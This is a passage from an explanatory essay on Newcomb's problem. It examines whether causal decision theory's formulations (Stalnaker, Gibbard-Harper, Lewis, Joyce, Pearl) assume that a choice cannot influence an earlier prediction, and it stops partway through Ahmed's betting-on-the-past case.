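# Can causal decision theory allow a choice to bear on an earlier prediction?

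## Newcomb's problem and the question it raises

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent may take one box or two. Someone who is good at predicting such choices has already decided how much money to put in one of the boxes, based on a prediction of her choice. Two rules of choice that seem equally sensible lead to opposite choices.

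The disagreement has become a standard test for two theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an option by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that she takes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an option by what she should expect it to cause. Causal theorists usually favour taking both boxes, arguing that the money is already there or missing and nothing the agent does now will change that. This argument assumes that the choice has no causal influence on the prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether that assumption is part of CDT itself or only part of the story.

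### The set-up

The statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes the order of events in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The agent enters a facility and spends a short while in an examination room, where the Predictor studies her in order to predict her choice. It may draw on brain measurements, school grades, place of birth or anything else it can learn about her. After she leaves the room, it makes its prediction and fills two boxes. A transparent box always gets $1,000. An opaque box gets $1,000,000 if the Predictor expects her to take only that box (one-boxing), and nothing if it expects her to take both (two-boxing). Nobody can alter the contents after that. The agent then goes to a second room, thinks for as long as she likes, makes her choice and keeps the contents of whatever she takes. She knows all of these rules and the Predictor's record, but not what it predicted.

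That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal regards it as crucial that the agent stops to think after the boxes are filled. If she did her thinking before the prediction, it could influence the prediction by ordinary means, and the two theories might no longer disagree. He also requires that the Predictor be part of the physical world, unable to see the future directly, and that the agent be free, in the everyday sense, to drop whatever view she held when she walked in.

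The Predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the prediction matches the choice. For simplicity, writers usually assume that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, but they disagree about how high it must be. Nozick wanted near certainty, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal doubts this, and notes that several recent authors use 0.9.

### The evidential calculation

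Both theories use expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes of an option, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. The probabilities are her credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The values are her utilities. In Newcomb's problem, these can be dollars if she cares only about the money and values each extra dollar equally.

The theories part over which probabilities to use. EDT uses conditional ones: how probable is a full opaque box, given that she takes only that box, and how probable is it given that she takes both? With R = 0.9 the sums are:

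- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. For any accuracy R, one-boxing comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A Predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. At R = 0.51 the figures are $510,000 against $491,000.

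The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. Neal notes that if it were only ten times the visible one, the threshold would rise to 0.55. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis expressed the condition as a difference between two credences. The evidential calculation favors one-boxing when the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds her credence in it given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

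The calculation assumes that R is the agent's own credence in a correct prediction, given each choice and everything else she knows. A good public record does not guarantee that. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the host's oracle is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle's only question to her was whether she was one. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about its contents, so EDT too favours taking both. Neal concludes that the story is not a proper Newcomb problem, since a proper one leaves the agent with no such private information.

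### The causal calculation

The objection to the evidential sum is that it treats evidence as influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second becomes more probable, but the first toss does not affect the second. Medical cases can have the same structure. A habit and a condition may share a cause, so that the habit is a sign of the condition but does not produce it. A person who gave up the habit would then lose something she enjoys without becoming healthier.

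To keep influence apart from evidence, one standard version of CDT relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent did a certain thing, whether or not she does it. The agent asks how probable it is that the million would be in the box if she took one box, and how probable it is that the million would be there if she took both. Since her choice does not cause the prediction, both answers equal her credence that the Predictor has already put the money in. Call that credence p. Then:

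- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent who is almost sure the box is empty (p = 0.01) compares $10,000 with $11,000, and one who is almost sure it is full (p = 0.99) compares $990,000 with $991,000. The accuracy R is not part of the calculation. It may affect her initial value of p, but p is the same for both options and so cannot affect their ranking.

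The same conclusion follows without any probabilities. One option dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world, and taking two boxes gives a better result than taking one in both columns of the table of outcomes. This is true even if the Predictor is known to be infallible. Some philosophers hold that with perfect accuracy the agent is simply choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Howard Sobel's reply that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

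Dominance reasoning does not always work, though. The same encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She mistakenly treats the result as settled, when studying would raise her chance of passing. A dominance argument works only if the option chosen does not affect which state obtains. For the causal theorist, Newcomb's problem meets this condition because taking one box is only a sign of what the Predictor did, whereas studying influences the exam result.

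One-boxers have a well-known taunt, "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" With a good Predictor, most of them go home with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, answered that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because there was none in the box when they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, give two-boxers a taunt of their own, "why ain't you richer?", since every one-boxer leaves a free thousand behind. Neither question is likely to convert anyone, and Lewis conceded a standoff, because an evidential theorist thinks an option is rational if the agent can expect a large enough reward given that option.

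Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 who answered the question in the 2020 survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Support for two boxes was more common among the 48 decision theorists, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one, according to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

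### Where the independence comes from

The causal calculation depends on using the same p in both lines. If taking one box made the million more likely to be there, even by slightly more than one chance in a thousand, the causal sum would also favour one-boxing. Causal theorists can accept that an agent who expects the problem, and can still act before the Predictor examines her, would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because that would cause a favourable prediction. They object to one-boxing only once she can no longer influence the prediction.

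In a passage reproduced in Andreas Giger's forum post *Can anyone explain to me why CDT two-boxes?*, Nozick wrote that if one believes the choice causes the earlier prediction, "then there is no problem", and one takes only the opaque box. He then asked his readers to assume that the choice has no such effect. The Predictor examines the agent beforehand, and her state at that time helps to explain both the prediction and her later choice, but the choice does not help to explain the prediction. On this reading, causal independence is a stipulation of the puzzle. Teaching versions often state it explicitly, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) does by telling the student that the choice "will not cause their contents to change". Bourne and Caddick Bourne go further. They hold that the prediction need not even come before the choice, so long as the contents of the box do not causally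 depend on the choice. Without that condition, they argue, causal and evidential theorists would no longer choose differently.

Several writers have nonetheless proposed a closer connection between the choice and the prediction than the usual story allows. One proposal is backward causation, in which the choice causes the earlier prediction. Another is subjunctive dependence, in which the prediction and the choice would vary together because both result from the same computation. The Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* describes the output of the agent's decision algorithm as a logical fact that affects both. According to the simulation argument, if the Predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent now deliberating may be that simulation, in which case her choice influences the prediction in the ordinary forward direction.

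The discussion under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* raised the question of whether a theory that accepts one of these links, and recommends one-boxing because of it, is still CDT. In this forum post, a mathematics student argues that a causal decision-maker who might be a simulation should take one box. The post describes the choice's lack of influence on the prediction as the "traditionally held conclusion" of CDT. One commenter objected that "it's an axiom", not a conclusion, and that a theory that lets a decision act backwards "isn't called CDT anymore". The student replied that the argument involves no backward influence, since the simulated choice comes before the prediction.

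On the opposing view, CDT specifies how an agent should act on her causal beliefs but doesn't restrict what those beliefs are. Bourne and Caddick Bourne report that Nikk Effingham takes this kind of position on time travel. He thinks that in Newcomb cases involving time travel, a causal theorist should choose as the evidential theorist does, and can do so for causal reasons without giving up CDT. If the commenter is right, Effingham's traveller stops following CDT when she takes one box, whereas on Effingham's view she is applying it to an unusual world. The arithmetic is the same on both accounts, so the disagreement must be about what the definitions of CDT contain.

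## Checking the definitions for an assumption of independence

Philosophers worked out several definitions of causal decision theory between 1972 and 1999. Each gives a formula for the expected utility of an act. If the theory assumes that the prediction is independent of the choice, that assumption must be in these formulas or in the meaning of their terms.

### Conditionals about what would happen

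The earliest version is in a letter. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker came across Newcomb's problem in 1972 and wrote to David Lewis about it. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed that an agent should weight the utility of each outcome by the probability of a conditional, namely that the outcome would follow if she performed the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper then developed the proposal and made it public. In the notation now usual, their formula is

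U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum is over the possible outcomes O. P is the agent's credence, V(O) is the value she assigns to an outcome, and the boxed arrow stands for "if A were done, O would result". In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from ordinary deliberation, in which a person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if she performed each act.

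The formula doesn't mention time or limit what an outcome can be. Two-boxing follows from it only if one adds that the choice makes no difference to the million. Stalnaker thought there was only one rational choice in Newcomb's problem, but he added in brackets that he was "assuming there is no backwards causation in the case". That assumption is about the case and is not part of the formula.

Another example in the letter makes it unlikely that Stalnaker meant the formula to fix any causal facts. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks it equally likely that smoking sometimes causes cancer or that a genetic disposition to cancer merely accompanies a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker advises him to use the probability that he would get cancer if he smoked, which reflects both possibilities. The formula is meant for someone who does not know what causes what, so it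 can hardly settle that in advance.

Later authors changed the formula for a reason unrelated to the past. Gallow explains it in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. In that case, she gives no credence to either "I would lose $99" or "I would lose $100", so the sum is zero and the theory wrongly permits the bet.

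### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis avoided the difficulty by building the causal information into the states of the world. The formula in his 1981 article *Causal Decision Theory* is

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK)

C is the agent's credence, and V(AK) is the value of doing A if K is true. Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete hypothesis about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present choice. The phrase "do and do not" allows for hypotheses on which the prediction depends causally on her choice and for hypotheses on which it doesn't.

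For an agent who cares only about the money, the question is how the opaque box depends on what she does. Two acts and two possible conditions of the box give four patterns:

| Dependency hypothesis | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever I do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever I do | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if I one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if I two-box | $0 | $1,001,000 |

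Suppose she divides her credence equally between the first two hypotheses and gives none to the others. The sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Two-boxing wins by the familiar $1,000.

If the choice has no causal influence on the prediction, one of the first two hypotheses is true. An agent who is certain of that gives zero credence to the third and fourth, and the table shrinks to the causal calculation in its usual form, with p as her credence in "full whatever I do". In Lewis's framework, then, causal independence amounts to two zeros among the agent's credences. The formula has a place for all four rows. In the third row one-boxing is better by $999,000, so somebody who took backward causation seriously enough could apply Lewis's rule and leave the thousand behind. (The case for two-boxing needs slightly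 less than the two zeros, because equal credences in the third and fourth rows would cancel out.)

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* describes a decision situation by listing five things: the available acts, the dependency hypotheses, the outcomes, a credence function and a utility function. The agent brings her credences, including these zeros, to the theory, just as she brings her tastes. Two people facing the same boxes can therefore disagree about the causal facts and both follow CDT.

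Lewis's own hypotheses are more detailed than the four in the table. As Gallow explains, each specifies what the chance of every outcome would be, given every act. One such hypothesis gives the box a 0.9 chance of being full if the agent takes one box and a 0.1 chance if she takes both. A Predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 produces exactly these frequencies among one-boxers and two-boxers, but the frequencies don't establish the hypothesis. They would be the same if the choices had no effect and both the choice and the prediction came from the agent's earlier state of mind. The agent therefore needs some view about where the correlation comes from before she can assign credences to the rows.

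The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached nearly the same formula by sorting the facts into those that the agent's act may influence and those that it cannot, then taking the act's expected utility over the second group. The contents of the opaque box are usually put in the second group, along with everything else that happened before the choice. They are put there because the agent cannot influence them, and their earlier date is only a reason for thinking that the agent cannot.

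An agent has influence over an outcome, in the sense used here, if the outcome would be different had she acted differently. The common summary of CDT as a theory about what acts cause tends to hide this meaning. Gallow gives the example of a rock on its way to a window. If the agent also throws a rock, hers will knock the first one aside and break the window. Her throw would cause the breakage, but she has no influence over whether the window breaks, since it breaks either way. Gallow argues that Lewis and the other founders of the theory cared about influence in this sense. For Newcomb's problem, the causal question is therefore whether the prediction would be different if the choice were different.

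### Supposition and intervention

Howard Sobel and James Joyce put the causal part of the theory into the probabilities instead. Their formula is

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W)

where W ranges over complete possible worlds and Pᴬ is the agent's credence on the supposition that she does A. One obtains it by a procedure called imaging. The agent takes each world she thinks possible, asks what would have been the case there had she done A, and moves that world's probability to the result. Joyce had a reason for not relying on Lewis's chances. He asked his readers to imagine having one more child than they ever will, and to say what the chance is that she becomes a dentist. He thought that the question had no answer.

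In Newcomb's problem, one possible world is the one in which the agent takes one box and finds the million. When she supposes that she takes both, imaging moves that world's probability to another world. If she thinks she can't influence the prediction, the probability moves to the world where she takes both boxes and the million is still there. If she thinks the prediction would follow her choice, it moves to a world where she takes both and the opaque box is empty. Imaging works equally well in either case, but it has to start from an opinion about influence, which Joyce's formula does not supply.

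The version that uses causal models makes the same point visible. A causal model consists of a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and of numbers. *Causal decision theories*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that the numbers give the probability of each node for every combination of values of its immediate ancestors. Its example has the season, rain, a sprinkler, and a wet and slippery pavement. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the expression do(X = x) for reaching into such a model and setting one node by hand. If somebody turns the sprinkler on herself, the season no longer explains why it is on, so one deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler. The arrow from the sprinkler to the pavement stays, and the pavement gets wet. Expected utility is then

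U(A) = Σ P(O | do(A)) × V(O)

A simple model of Newcomb's problem has three nodes: the agent's inclination t when the Predictor examines her, her act a, and the prediction s. Arrows run from the inclination to the act and from the inclination to the prediction. The probability of any combination is

P(t, a, s) = P(t) × P(a | t) × P(s | t)

An intervention on the act removes the middle factor, which is the one for the arrow into the act:

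P(t, s | do(a)) = P(t) × P(s | t)

The act no longer appears on the right-hand side, so it cannot affect the prediction. Suppose half of all agents are inclined to one-box, everyone acts on their inclination, and the Predictor reads inclinations correctly nine times in ten. Someone who observes an agent taking one box should be 0.9 confident that the Predictor expected it. But the probability that the Predictor expected one-boxing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under both do(one-boxing) and do(two-boxing).

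If we add an arrow from the act to the prediction, the last factor becomes P(s | t, a), and the intervention leaves it unchanged because the arrow leads out of the act. If the prediction matches the act with probability 0.9 regardless of the inclination, then the probability that the Predictor expected one-boxing is 0.9 under do(one-boxing) and 0.1 under do(two-boxing). Pearl's operator is the same in both models. Omitting the arrow from the first graph built in the assumption that the choice does not affect the prediction, and the calculation only reproduced that assumption. Most people would have good reason to omit the arrow, but that reason comes from physics and the story about the examination room, not from the operator.

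### The unconditional credences

In a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis called it "essential" that his formula use the unconditional credences C(K) and not the credences conditional on the act, C(K | A). If any part of the formula is a defining commitment of CDT, this looks like a good candidate.

One can test it by making the change that Lewis ruled out. Take the agent from the last example, who is certain that her choice has no influence. Her unconditional credence in "full whatever I do" is 0.5, but it is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. With the conditional figures, Lewis's formula gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the evidential theorist's numbers to the dollar. That is no coincidence, since Lewis's V obeys the general rule

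V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × V(AK)

for any way of dividing up the possibilities. Putting C(K | A) into his formula turns it into EDT, even though the agent remains certain that the prediction is out of her reach.

The opposite test keeps C(K) as the weighting but changes the agent's mind about the causal facts, by moving credence from the first row of the table to the third. Her best option may change, but she is still averaging over dependency hypotheses with unconditional credences, as Lewis recommended. So it seems that the use of unconditional credences defines the theory, and zero credence in the third and fourth rows does not.

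Lewis's rule relies on a kind of independence that is easy to confuse with the independence of the prediction. He called dependency hypotheses "act-independent states" in a causal sense, because the agent's choice does not influence which of them is true. Similarly, flipping a light switch changes whether the lamp is lit, but not whether the switch controls the lamp. If the hypothesis "full only if I one-box" is true, it is true whatever the agent chooses, even though the contents of the box depend entirely on her choice. A reader who learns that "the states" in CDT are independent of the act, and who takes those states to be a full box and an empty one, will attribute a stronger claim to Lewis than he made.

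### How independence came to look like an axiom

Nozick's influence is part of the explanation. He wrote in 1969, before anybody had formulated CDT, and Neal notes that he expressly declined to consider influence backwards in time. Nearly everyone learned the problem from him, and so learned it with that exclusion. But he did not think that the past could not be influenced simply because it was past. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes him as saying that the crucial question is "whether the actions influence or affect which state obtains". Nozick's evidence was a variation in which the Predictor makes the prediction, the agent chooses, and only then does the money go into the box. The choice still seems to make no difference to the contents, even though it now comes before them.

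Nozick returned to the subject in 1974, in comments that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Some readers of Gardner's column had suggested that a real Predictor might force us to accept backward causality. Newcomb objected that the Predictor could write down an expression for a whole number, with the million payable only if the number is prime, and that a choice could not determine whether a number is prime. Nozick replied on the readers' behalf that the choice would affect only which expression the Predictor had written. He probably would not have defended the idea if he had thought that the theory of rational choice excluded it.

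A second source of the assumption is the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which many accounts of expected utility still follow. Savage multiplied the utility of an act in each state by the probability of the state, and used the same probability for every act. This gives bad advice when the act affects the state, as with the student who decides that studying is pointless. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used conditional probabilities instead, so his theory covers states that depend probabilistically on acts, which Titelbaum counts as an improvement in *Decision Theory*. CDT went back to Savage's fixed probabilities, and so it seems to have taken over his assumption of independence.

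In one place it did so explicitly. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, describes how Gibbard put the theory on Savage's foundations by adding two further conditions to his axioms. One of them, Instrumental Act Independence, requires the agent to be certain, for every act A and every state S, that

(A □→ S) ≡ S

In words, S obtains if and only if S would obtain if she did A. This is an explicit assumption of independence among the axioms of CDT.

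The condition, however, restricts the choice of states. Suppose that the box is full only if the agent takes one box, and that she is going to take both. The box is in fact empty, yet it would be full if she took one, so the condition fails for the state "the box is full". It holds for the four dependency hypotheses, since each has the same truth value whichever act she performs. Joyce concludes that Savage's axioms are "only appropriately applied" when Gibbard's conditions hold. An agent who believes in backward causation must describe her problem with different states, but the axiom does not require her to give up the belief.

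Other foundations for the theory don't include the condition. Armendt started from a different set of axioms and picked out suitable states by the agent's preferences, without mentioning influence. Joyce complained that it was hard to see "where causality comes into the picture at all." Joyce's own theorem can be used for both EDT and CDT. The evidential theorist adds a condition that makes supposition equivalent to ordinary conditional probability, and the causal theorist adds whatever conditions she thinks will capture the agent's causal beliefs.

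Game theory encourages the same habit. Economists test whether a set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium by checking that no player could do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. If the Predictor wants to be right, and neither side sees the other's move, Newcomb's problem has only one equilibrium, in which the agent takes both boxes and the Predictor expects it. Whatever the prediction, she gains $1,000 by switching from one box to two, so one-boxing cannot be part of an equilibrium.

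Yet the definition of equilibrium holds strategies fixed, and a strategy need not be a single move. If the Predictor sees the choice first, its strategy can be the plan "predict whatever she does". If that plan stays fixed while the agent switches from one box to two, the prediction switches too, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, thought this was the right comparison because he took Newcomb's problem to be equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. Nozick replied that anyone who says so must explain why the original case seems so much less clear. They disagreed about which game was being played, but both accepted the definition of equilibrium.

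Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the whole dispute to a disagreement of this kind. They argue that the two recommendations presume different Bayes nets, or graphs of probabilistic dependence, linking the choice and the prediction. Neal objects that on one of their readings the prediction is probabilistically independent of the choice, which would mean the Predictor has no skill. His objection seems correct, since causal theorists deny that the choice influences the prediction, not that the two are correlated. Still, Wolpert and Benford are right to look for the disagreement in the model a player starts from.

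Summaries of the argument can leave out a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Stalnaker's proposal states that the act does not affect the prediction's probability "because the prediction occurs prior to the act." Stalnaker's letter includes an explicit assumption about backward causation, but the summary cites only the order of events. *Timeless Decision Theory* also omits the assumption when it presents the causal theorists' view. This is harmless for nearly every purpose, but concluding that the prediction is unaffected because it came earlier requires the premise that causes never come after their effects. A student who reads only the short version could reasonably take that premise to be part of the theory.

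### The best case for calling it definitional

A better argument starts from the conditionals in the formulas. People who imagine an infallible Predictor and an agent who took both boxes can hear two conditionals as true: that if she had taken one box, the Predictor would have expected it and she would be a millionaire, and that if she had taken one box, the opaque box would still have been empty. Gallow points out that causal theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences. They may insist on this reading whatever ordinary English allows. Even *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how to understand the conditional that defines their theory.

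With this stipulation, CDT does contain a rule about what stays the same, so the online commenter who called independence an axiom had a point. An agent who accepts the usual story, in which her choice has no causal route to the prediction, must hold the prediction fixed. If she lets it vary just because the other reading of "if I had taken one box" sounds natural, she has replaced the conditional that defines the theory. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that those attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop using counterfactuals to explain CDT.

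The rule, though, is to hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence, and it does not specify what that includes. The prediction would be independent of the choice by definition only if we added that nothing can influence what came before it. David Hume's definition of a cause does require that it precede its effect. Under that definition, the third and fourth dependency hypotheses are contradictions whenever the prediction comes first, so a coherent agent must give them zero credence. But this is a contested definition of causation, not part of the decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* describes the possibility Hume excluded, that an effect could precede its cause in time and still causally depend on it.

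Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce did not want their theory to depend on any one definition of causal influence. Gallow collects the passages in which they leave the definition open. Skyrms expected causal theorists to disagree about it. Joyce listed three acceptable approaches, based on probabilities, chances and counterfactuals, and said only which he preferred. Lewis called the differences over dependency hypotheses "small matters" compared with the agreement on how to calculate with them.

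Gallow would apply the rule even to the laws of nature. He does not believe that they would be different if he chose differently. But if somebody convinced him that they would be, on the causal reading of the conditional, he says he would conclude that his choice influences the laws. He would not conclude that causal decision theory was false or that he had stopped using it. Similarly, a two-boxer who became convinced that the prediction would be different if she chose differently, on the same causal reading, could take one box and still be following causal decision theory.

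## Choosing what to hold fixed when supposing another choice

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty may wonder whether she would have been a millionaire if she had taken only that box. The answer is yes if she holds the Predictor's success fixed, and no if she holds the prediction fixed. She can't hold both fixed while changing her choice, so "if I had chosen otherwise" has no definite meaning until she decides which facts stay the same.

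Philosophers have proposed holding fixed the past, the laws of nature, or the Predictor's correctness. Most causal theorists hold the past fixed. This works well as long as the past leaves the agent's choice open, but it causes problems if the past and the laws together determine that choice.

### Keeping the past

The standard account comes from Lewis's 1979 article *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If A had happened, O would have happened" is true if O happens in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A happens. The difficult part is saying what counts as similar. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out Lewis's answer for a deterministic world, in which the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time allow only one history. The most similar worlds match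 ours until A or slightly before. Then a small violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle, brings A about, and afterwards events follow our laws again.

For the two-boxer, the miracle might be a few neurons firing differently just before she reaches out. The Predictor had set up the boxes well before that, so the prediction and the empty box stay the same in the imagined world. This is why the usual causal calculation uses the same p in both lines.

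A backtracking counterfactual is a claim that the past would have been different if the present had been different. For example, someone who took both boxes might say that if she had taken one, she would have been a different sort of person that morning, and the Predictor would have noticed. Lewis accepted that people sometimes talk like this, but he thought such readings required a special context, and he excluded them from his account of causal dependence.

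He considered excluding them by definition, with a rule that the past always stays the same, but rejected this partly because it would make it true by definition that the present never affects the past. Stories about time travel and precognition seem to describe possible events, however unlikely, and he did not want a theory of conditionals to rule such events out. His ranking of worlds therefore does not depend on which events come earlier or later. It gives most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of law, then to making the region of exact match as big as possible, and less weight to avoiding small violations.

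Lewis argued that this ranking keeps the past fixed because of how our world happens to work. One small miracle is enough to send history in a new direction, but bringing it back into exact agreement with our future would take a great many, because even a minor event leaves many traces. If the agent had taken one box, there would be different fingerprints, different memories and different light reflected from her hand, and a miracle would have to remove each of these differences. The most similar worlds therefore share our past but not our future. Lewis thought this asymmetry was contingent and might be absent from a very simple world, such as one containing a single atom. Kment's summary of the account also includes an exception for earlier events that the choice influences. An agent who believes in backward causation can use Lewis's conditionals and still let the prediction vary with her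 choice.

### Keeping the laws

When they suppose a different choice, some philosophers would rather also suppose a different past than a "miracle", or violation of the actual laws of nature. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) discusses Cian Dorr's example of the problem. Suppose determinism is true and Dorr did not blink a moment ago. The laws and the earlier state of the world together ruled out a blink, so if he had blinked, either the laws or that earlier state would have been different. It sounds absurd that a blink would have required different laws of nature, and almost as absurd that it would have required a different past.

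Dorr prefers to hold the laws fixed. The imagined world then differs from ours at every earlier time, though perhaps only very slightly. This doesn't automatically favour one-boxing, because a few particles could have been in slightly different places that morning without changing what the Predictor noticed in the examination room. But suppose the Predictor measured the agent's exact physical state and calculated her choice from it. Using the same method under the same laws, it would probably have measured something different and made a different prediction.

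### Keeping the Predictor's correctness

Terence Horgan defended one-boxing with a backtracking argument in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). He granted that two-boxing follows if the past is held fixed, but he thought the agent had a good practical reason to read her conditionals differently. She is almost certain that the Predictor is right about her, so she expects the prediction to match whichever option she takes. She is nearly sure she will never take one box and find it empty, so that case seems a poor guide to what one-boxing would get her. If she holds the Predictor's correctness fixed instead of the past, one-boxing would bring a million and two-boxing a thousand. A two-boxer can answer that this only restates how strongly the choice and the prediction are correlated. Horgan later described the dispute as a stalemate.

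His reading also works for a fallible Predictor. Suppose R = 0.9, and the agent assumes that choosing otherwise would not have changed whether the Predictor was right about her. With her credences in conditionals read this way, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the evidential figures, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. In Lewis's table, she has put 0.9 of her credence on "full only if I one-box" and 0.1 on "full only if I two-box". But she has only changed what she means by "if", and a causal theorist would not accept that as a reason to move credence into those rows.

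The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny thinks that the two readings reflect two ideas of freedom. In Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, the two-boxer assumes independent free choice. This means that nothing outside the future light cone of her decision, which is the region that a signal from it could reach, would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. For any fact Q outside that region and any available choice A,

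Q ⟺ (A > Q)

where A > Q means that if she chose A, Q would be true. The one-boxer assumes contingent free choice. She could have chosen otherwise, but the prediction would have been correct if she had. Fourny counts his approach as causal decision theory in the sense that it uses counterfactuals and not conditional probabilities, though it also allows backtracking. He does not think that the choice causes the prediction, since he restricts causation to the future light cone.

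Fourny's description of the two-boxer is not quite fair. His definition of independent free choice also requires the choice to be statistically uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone. An ordinary two-boxer accepts that her choice is correlated with the prediction and denies only that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. The evidence for contingent free choice also has a gap. The Predictor in Fourny's version has been right in a thousand games out of a thousand, but this record covers only the choices that players made. It would be the same whether or not the Predictor would have been right about the choices they didn't make.

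Fourny had already applied the idea to game theory. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, considers players who are rational and correctly predict each other in every possible world, including the worlds in which they act differently. One of the examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
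| Cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

A player who defects gets 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, and 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, so both defect in the only Nash equilibrium.

Fourny's solution, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, works by repeatedly eliminating outcomes. A player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting but only 0 by cooperating, so if she foresaw an outcome worth less than 1 to her, she would defect to avoid it. This eliminates both outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator gets 0. With only mutual defection and mutual cooperation left, cooperating guarantees 2 and defecting brings 1. This eliminates mutual defection, so both players cooperate.

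The same procedure works when the players' positions differ, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes. An equilibrium does not always exist, but when one does, it is unique, and any other outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. In symmetric games, the equilibrium agrees with Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", in which players expect to reach the same decision because they reason in the same way.

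The second round of elimination works only if the mixed outcomes are impossible. If one player could defect while the other still cooperated, she would get 3, and mutual cooperation would break down. Fourny replies that the players need only believe that they predict each other perfectly, whether or not they do. That may explain why people with this belief cooperate, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the belief.

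### Ahmed's bets under determinism

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two cases in which keeping the past fixed appears to lead to bad choices, even though it may seem the safest of these rules. In the version of Betting on the Past that Kment uses, the agent is certain that determinism is true. She must choose between two bets on a proposition P, raising her arm to take Bet 1 or leaving it down to take Bet 2. P is that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, made it inevitable that she would take Bet 2.

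| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P concerns yesterday and the laws, and she cannot influence either. If q is her credence in P and she keeps the past fixed, the expected values are:

- Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

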